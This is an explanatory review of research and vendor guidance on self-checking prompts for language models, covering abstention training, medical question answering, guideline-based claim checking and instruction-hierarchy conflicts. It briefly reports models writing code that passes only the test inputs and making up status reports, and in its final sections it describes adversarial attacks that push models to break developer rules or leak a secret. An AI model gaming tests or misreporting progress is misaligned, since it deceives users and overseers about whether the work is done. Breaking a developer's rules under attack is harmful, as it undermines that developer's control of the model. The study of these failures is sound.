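A good check should lose few right answers for a given reduction in errors. VeriFY lost fewer than a simpler method that trains a model to refuse questions it had got wrong. Gemma-3-12B's share of wrong answers was similar with VeriFY (7.2%) and the simpler method (6.4%), but its share of right answers was 70.9% with VeriFY, compared with 62.4%.

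VeriFY's advantage over a method that needs no training was less consistent. In that method, a model samples several more answers and withholds its first answer if fewer than half of them agree with it. Gemma-2-9B got 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong this way, almost the same as with VeriFY. Qwen2.5-3B got only 14.8% right, because it withheld nearly everything. Altinisik and colleagues explain that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether two answers agreed, which is a failure to carry out the check rather than a lack of knowledge. They suggest using a stronger model as the judge.

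They also tried disrupting the model's answer, without training it, by inserting an unrelated question and answer into its reply just before it answered. In some runs, the insertion came after a first draft. They measured precision (the share of given answers that were right) and recall, which falls whenever a model withholds an answer it originally got right. The disruption raised Gemma-2-2B's precision from 58.9% to 94.3%, but its recall was only 56.4%, compared with 91.2% for VeriFY.

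The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.6 for the disruption and 81.7 for VeriFY. The untrained model would score about 74 if its recall were counted as 100%, so the disruption was worse than leaving the model alone. With a draft included, the disruption scored 74.5, which is no real gain over the untrained model.

Altinisik and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that models must learn this kind of reasoning about uncertainty in training, because an unrelated trivia question is not a check on a model's claims. They did not give the VeriFY steps as a prompt to a model without this training, and they did not test Chain-of-Verification, the natural comparison.

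Training examples made with one model did not work well for another. Gemma-2-9B withheld only 1.5% of its answers after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15.3% after training on its own examples. The team attributes this to differences in how model families represent uncertainty. But Gemma-2-2B also withheld only 4.3% after training on examples from Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family. A simpler explanation for both results is that the examples reflect what another model knows, so they do little to help a model recognize what it doesn't know itself.

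Medical researchers have also tried giving models an explicit way to decline to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, added an abstention option to multiple-choice questions. This increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing essential details from the questions did. However, they measured uncertainty by counting the options that remained plausible, so the extra option alone could raise it. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention, and larger models were not consistently better at it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, accuracy was higher when the prompt let models answer "I don't know", but the difference was not statistically significant.

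### Missing facts and wavering answers

Researchers can test how often missing knowledge is the obstacle by supplying the knowledge and seeing which errors disappear. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran did this with five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025, revised in 2026). They grouped training questions in medicine, law and maths by similarity and had GPT-5 write a short guide for each group, containing background knowledge, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. For each new question, a program added the five most relevant guides to the small model's prompt.

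One question concerns a patient with ulcerative colitis, a fever and a rigid, swollen abdomen. According to the background knowledge in the guide, an X-ray confirms toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the bowel, and doctors should avoid colonoscopy. The guide's procedure puts the X-ray first, and its list of mistakes includes starting with a CT scan. Without the guide, every model got this question wrong on every attempt.

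The guides raised average accuracy from 64.3% to 74.9% on medical exam questions, from 50.9% to 54.2% on law, and from 84.1% to 86.5% on maths. Guides chosen at random lowered all three averages, so the guides' layout can't explain the gains.

Alkiek and colleagues then had each model answer each practice question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they assumed that the model lacked a fact. If some were right, they assumed that it knew enough but wavered. They gave four of the models one part of the guide at a time and counted a question as fixed only if three new answers were all right. (The figures below subtract the questions that three new answers fixed with no help.)

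Background knowledge alone corrected the answers to 20% of the medical questions that a model had always missed, and to about 10% of those in law. Procedures and lists of mistakes helped only on questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. On law questions that a model rarely got right, the lists of mistakes corrected 19% of answers and the background knowledge 14%, probably because the models had often learned the rule but confused two similar options. Voting over three answers and turning on the models' reasoning mode each corrected less than 7% of the always-missed questions in every subject.

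This qualifies the compliance argument that Yaron and colleagues based on a test with supplied documents. A model that has to recall the facts can follow every checking step and still be unable to produce the right answer. The warnings in this study were also much more specific than "check your claims", since GPT-5 wrote them after seeing the small models' mistakes. If those warnings couldn't help with the questions the models always missed, a general instruction to be careful is unlikely to.

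A better check could still correct many errors, even though models lack some of the knowledge they need. Gemma 4 E2B got 57.2% of the medical test questions right and always missed about 25% of the practice questions. If no check could correct its answers to questions like those, a perfect check could still raise its score to about 75%. In maths, the models got about 16% of the test questions wrong but always missed only about 6% of the practice questions, so a check could probably correct more than half of their errors. But voting over three answers achieved little of the possible gain in medicine, raising Gemma's score by less than a point.

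The division between missing facts and wavering is approximate. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would get all five attempts wrong about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A model can also know a fact and consistently misapply it. The models often failed to apply a fact even when they were given it. On questions where both the guides and a set of textbook passages contained the deciding fact, the models corrected 65% of their wrong answers with the guides and 58% with the passages.

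### Review prompts on medical questions

Prompting models to review their reasoning, without supplying any facts, has had little effect on their accuracy on medical exams. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, reason step by step, then review their reasoning for factual errors and logical flaws up to ten times. The table shows accuracy before and after review.

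| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

No score changed by more than 2 points, and GPT-4o's drop on HeadQA was a difference of two questions. GPT-4o approved its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each test, so few answers could change. GPT-4o-mini revised its answers more often, but its scores moved by about the same amount. This comparison is fairer than those that allow step-by-step reasoning only during the review, because the first answers here already included it.

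Showing a model examples of earlier hallucinations may work better than asking it to review its work. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), such examples improved all five models tested by 1% to 9%. The gains were significant for DeepSeek, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but not for BioMistral, which had further training on medical text. BioMistral could read only about 4,000 tokens at once, and long hospital discharge notes left little room for the examples. The notes supplied the facts about each patient, so this result is weak evidence about recall.

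### Checking recalled claims against guidelines

The obvious remedy for missing knowledge is to look the facts up. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this on 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because a different model did the checking and had outside text, but it shows what can go wrong even when the facts are available.

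The researchers ran each question three times with each of four ways of finding passages, which produced 1,920 final answers. They examined all 606 claims that the checker had rejected in the first round. Only 284 (47%) were real errors, while 235 agreed with the guidelines and 87 matched either another source or a different version of the guidelines.

Correction worked fairly well on real errors: the rewriting model fully corrected 38 of 59 distinct errors. But it also had to rewrite correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, and 15 of these 75 distinct claims ended up wrong.

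The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors that the checker had flagged. Corrections introduced 17 of them (35%), and another 26 were original errors that the model failed to fix. The errors appeared in 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. Counted by claim, errors fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49. Masimov and colleagues describe the overall improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers.

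These figures also leave out errors that the checker missed. A doctor who didn't know the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five mistakes, including a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, far more than the 49 they counted. Corrections therefore probably caused much less than 35% of all the errors in the final answers, unless they also introduced many that the checker missed.

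A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Using a stronger checker had limited benefit. When GPT-5.4 judged the 606 rejected claims using the same passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines. Correcting only the claims that both models rejected would have raised the share of justified corrections from 47% to 61%, but would have left 50 real errors uncorrected.

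## Frontier models that already check their own work

Most controlled experiments on checking prompts have used small models or models that their developers have since replaced, although Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4. Frontier models in 2026 usually reason before they answer and may check their work without being asked, so results for Qwen2.5 or GPT-4o may not apply to them. Much of the public information about these newer models comes from the companies that sell them.

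Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommended in November 2026 asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before finishing. Anthropic says this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and maths. It makes one exception for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026.

### Different advice for different models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer", along with any that have a second agent verify the work. Opus 5 already checks its own answers, and these instructions make it check more than it needs to, which Anthropic calls over-verification. According to Anthropic, removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". Anthropic also advises developers to remove separate checking stages from software they built around earlier models.

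A month earlier, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gave almost the opposite advice for long tasks. It recommends telling Fable 5 to set up a method of checking its work and use it at regular intervals. It also recommends having the model say plainly what it has not verified and compare each claim of progress with a tool result, such as the output of a command it ran. In Anthropic's tests, this comparison "nearly eliminated" made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them.

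Overall capability doesn't seem to explain why Opus 5 needs fewer reminders than Fable 5, since Opus 5 is not more capable overall, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The type of work explains some of the contrast, because Anthropic's advice for Fable 5 is for runs that can last hours or days, when an early mistake can affect a lot of later work. But Anthropic also promotes Opus 5 for long tasks, so the two models probably differ in how readily they check their work, perhaps because of how Anthropic trained them.

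Whether a model checks its work without being asked can change from one release to the next. Anthropic lists verification on coding tasks among the ways Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 differ from their predecessors. It doesn't list verification among the differences between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, which suggests that Opus 5.5, like Opus 5, checks without being asked. But Anthropic's general guide, which advises developers to request a check, makes an exception only for Opus 5. The advice therefore still covers Fable 5.2, although Anthropic says on the product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model verifies its changes "without much pushing". Anthropic tells developers to retest any technique it describes for one model before using it on another.

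OpenAI gives broader advice for GPT-5.5, which is no longer its newest model. The company recommends that developers start with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of copying every instruction from an older prompt. Under that advice, developers would keep an old checking instruction only if the task needed it.

### Advice without published figures

Anthropic's guides give no figures for any of these effects, including how often a check turns a right answer into a wrong one. "Reliably" could mean that a check fixes most of the remaining errors or only some of them. There is some reason to trust Anthropic's advice, because it can test its models far more thoroughly than most outsiders can and its advice on Opus 5 should reduce what its customers pay. But without the data, nobody else can tell how large the effects are or which tasks they apply to.

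An instruction to check answers could become less worthwhile as models make fewer errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a check uses 3,000 extra tokens per answer, fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks no right ones. For a model that gets 70 of 100 answers right, the check fixes 6 answers, using 50,000 tokens for each. For a model that gets 95 right, it uses 300,000 tokens to fix one answer. If the second model has already checked its work, its remaining errors are ones that it missed, so another check may fix fewer than 20% of them, as Gemini Pro's small gains from review suggest.

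A developer who removes the instruction can see the savings quickly, but a small loss of accuracy is much harder to detect. If a model succeeds on about 90% of tasks, and its runs with and without the instruction are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ number of tasks in each run)

With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 tasks. If a developer removes the self-checking instruction and the score on 200 tasks stays the same, the model's accuracy could still have fallen by several points.

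Developers can also change how much a Claude model checks its work by adjusting its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks. Anthropic says that Fable 5 often verifies its work very well at higher effort. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an article in the Product Compass newsletter, found in an informal test that extra effort led to more rechecking and more caveats but not to more correct answers. The test varied effort rather than the prompt, so it provides little evidence about the effect of instructions to check.

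*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, which covers Anthropic's programming tool, separates a failure to do the work from a lack of ability, much as Yaron and colleagues separate compliance from knowledge. If Claude fails because it skipped a file or didn't run the tests, Anthropic recommends a higher effort level. If Claude had everything it needed, clearly tried and still failed, Anthropic recommends a more capable model. This is a sensible first diagnosis, although a model might also skip a test because it isn't capable enough to recognize that the test matters.

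Opus 5 would suit a more direct experiment, because developers can turn off its thinking at all but the two highest effort levels. They could run the same questions with and without a checking instruction, first with thinking on and then off. If Opus 5 already checks its work while it thinks, making the instruction redundant, the instruction should help more with thinking off. The questions should not require tools, because without thinking Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never runs. That could lower its score for reasons unrelated to checking.

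The same experiment isn't possible on Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, because their thinking is always on. Asking a model not to deliberate is no substitute, since Anthropic found that this did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Outside researchers also can't repeat some of the older experiments on recent Claude models. Tsui planted errors by writing the start of Claude Sonnet 4's reply, but Anthropic stopped supporting this starting with its Claude 4.6 models. Theron's method, which changes the confidence figures in a half-finished solution, needs the same kind of access. Opus 5 and Fable 5 may also decline prompts that ask them to write out their reasoning, which could interfere with a protocol like Yin's.

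### Checks with tools and checks from memory

Coding gives a model unusually good evidence of its own mistakes. If a model writes a function that returns 11 and runs a test that expects 12, the test fails even if the model had judged the code correct. The failure shows that something is wrong and what a correct function should return. Misremembering a date produces no such signal, so a model can be very good at verifying code and still state false facts with confidence.

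Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to give the model a check it can run, such as a test suite, a build or a screenshot comparison. Without one, the model can judge only whether the work looks finished.

A good instruction also specifies what to look for. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* includes an example in which the model must find each place where the code logs an error and confirm that the entry includes the request's ID but not its contents. The model reports any violation by file and line, then fixes it. Each check has a yes-or-no answer in the code, so the model doesn't have to invent a test, something Yin's models almost never managed to do.

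Anthropic reports that Opus 5 works best on visual tasks when it can crop an image and inspect the parts, and that giving it tools is more cost-effective than relying on more thinking alone.

A passed test shows only that the code works for the cases tested. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes focuses on making tests pass instead of solving the general problem, and suggests telling it not to write code that works only for the test inputs. A model that wrote such code could truthfully report that every test passed, even though the program would fail for a real user.

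When people ask how much medicine to give a child, Anthropic relies on the product label rather than on self-checking. It supplies developers with an instruction for Claude to take doses of over-the-counter medicines from the label instead of from memory. If Claude can search the web, it checks the label before answering. If it can't, it gives no dose and refers the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Searching takes some time and money, and giving no dose leaves the question unanswered, but both are better than a confidently misremembered dose.

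Newer models are not always more cautious about facts they recall. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. By contrast, the training by Altinisik and colleagues reduced both right and wrong answers.

Progress reports are easier to check than recalled facts because the evidence is in the session record. When Fable 5 compares "all tests passed" with the output of the test run, it is doing something close to grounding. Anthropic applies the same principle in an instruction for agents that handle payments and records. Claude may say that a check was done only if a tool result showed it before Claude acted. Otherwise, Claude must name the person who said the check was done. This prevents Claude from presenting a person's assurance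 as its own verification.

Developers can also have a separate agent do the check. Anthropic describes a system for coding sessions of several hours in which one agent plans, another writes the software and a third evaluates it. For Fable 5, Anthropic says that verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. This fits the results for Chain-of-Verification, where hiding the draft helped. However, a fresh copy of the same model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

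### Checking compliance with a rule

A model without tools can still check its work against a written rule. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studies what happens when a model receives conflicting instructions. Developers usually want their standing instructions to outrank the user's, and the user's to outrank any instructions in a document or email that the model reads. The experiments used Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, all newer than the models in most studies of checking prompts.

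In a preliminary test, the developer's instructions required Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its last response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the rule from the request, and never when there were eight. Yet it answered correctly almost every time the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with its instructions or whether its response had broken them. Gemma could detect the violation but usually didn't act on the rule unless someone asked about it.

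Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two ways. In the first, another copy of the model checks for a conflict while the main copy starts its response. If the other copy finds one, the program discards the response, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model finishes a draft, checks it against the rules, and rewrites it if it finds a violation. Checking the draft takes longer, but it can also catch cases where the model interpreted the rule correctly but broke it anyway. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its response.

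The main test had 541 conflicts over rules that a program could check, such as how many bullet points to use or which words to avoid. The researchers ran each conflict with zero, four and eight unrelated exchanges between the rule and the request. Checking the draft reduced violations by 81% to 99%, depending on the model.

These percentages are relative to each model's starting rate, so the same percentage reduction prevents fewer violations in a model like Gemma, which started with a fairly low violation rate.

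A fixed reminder of which instructions take priority, placed after the conflicting request, also cut violations sharply, but by less than either check. The reminder is closer to an ordinary self-monitoring prompt, because both checks need a program to run the model again and act on its answer. These results are good evidence for a separate, focused check, but they don't show that adding "check that you followed the rules" to a prompt would work as well.

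Unlike Tsui's tests of "Wait", the study included cases with nothing to correct. On requests compatible with the rules, the checks had a negligible effect on response quality, but median response time rose by 17% with the check for conflicts and by 48% with the check of the draft.

The benefits were smaller against an attacker who kept adjusting the request after seeing the model's responses. Kariyappa and Suh tested each model on 160 such cases.

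| Model | Successful attacks, with a check for conflicts | Successful attacks, with a check of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −56% | −49% |
| GPT-5.3 | −45% | −30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | modest reduction | modest reduction |

The fixed reminder helped Gemma, had little effect on GPT-5.3, and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable. So a general warning can do harm even when a specific check helps.

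The two checks also failed at different points. In almost all the attacks that succeeded despite the check for conflicts, the second copy had found the conflict and warned the main model, which broke the rule anyway. The check of the draft flagged a problem in far fewer of the attacks that succeeded despite it, so the model had often accepted a response that broke the rule. In a separate test on protecting secrets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also mistakenly approved refusals that quoted the phrase it was supposed to keep private.

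A model can enforce the rule "respond only in English" using just the rule and the response, but checking whether a response is true also requires the relevant facts. A statement that Eisenhower was president in 1950 follows the English rule and is still false. Adding the rule "state only true facts" wouldn't help unless the model had the correct information about who was president.
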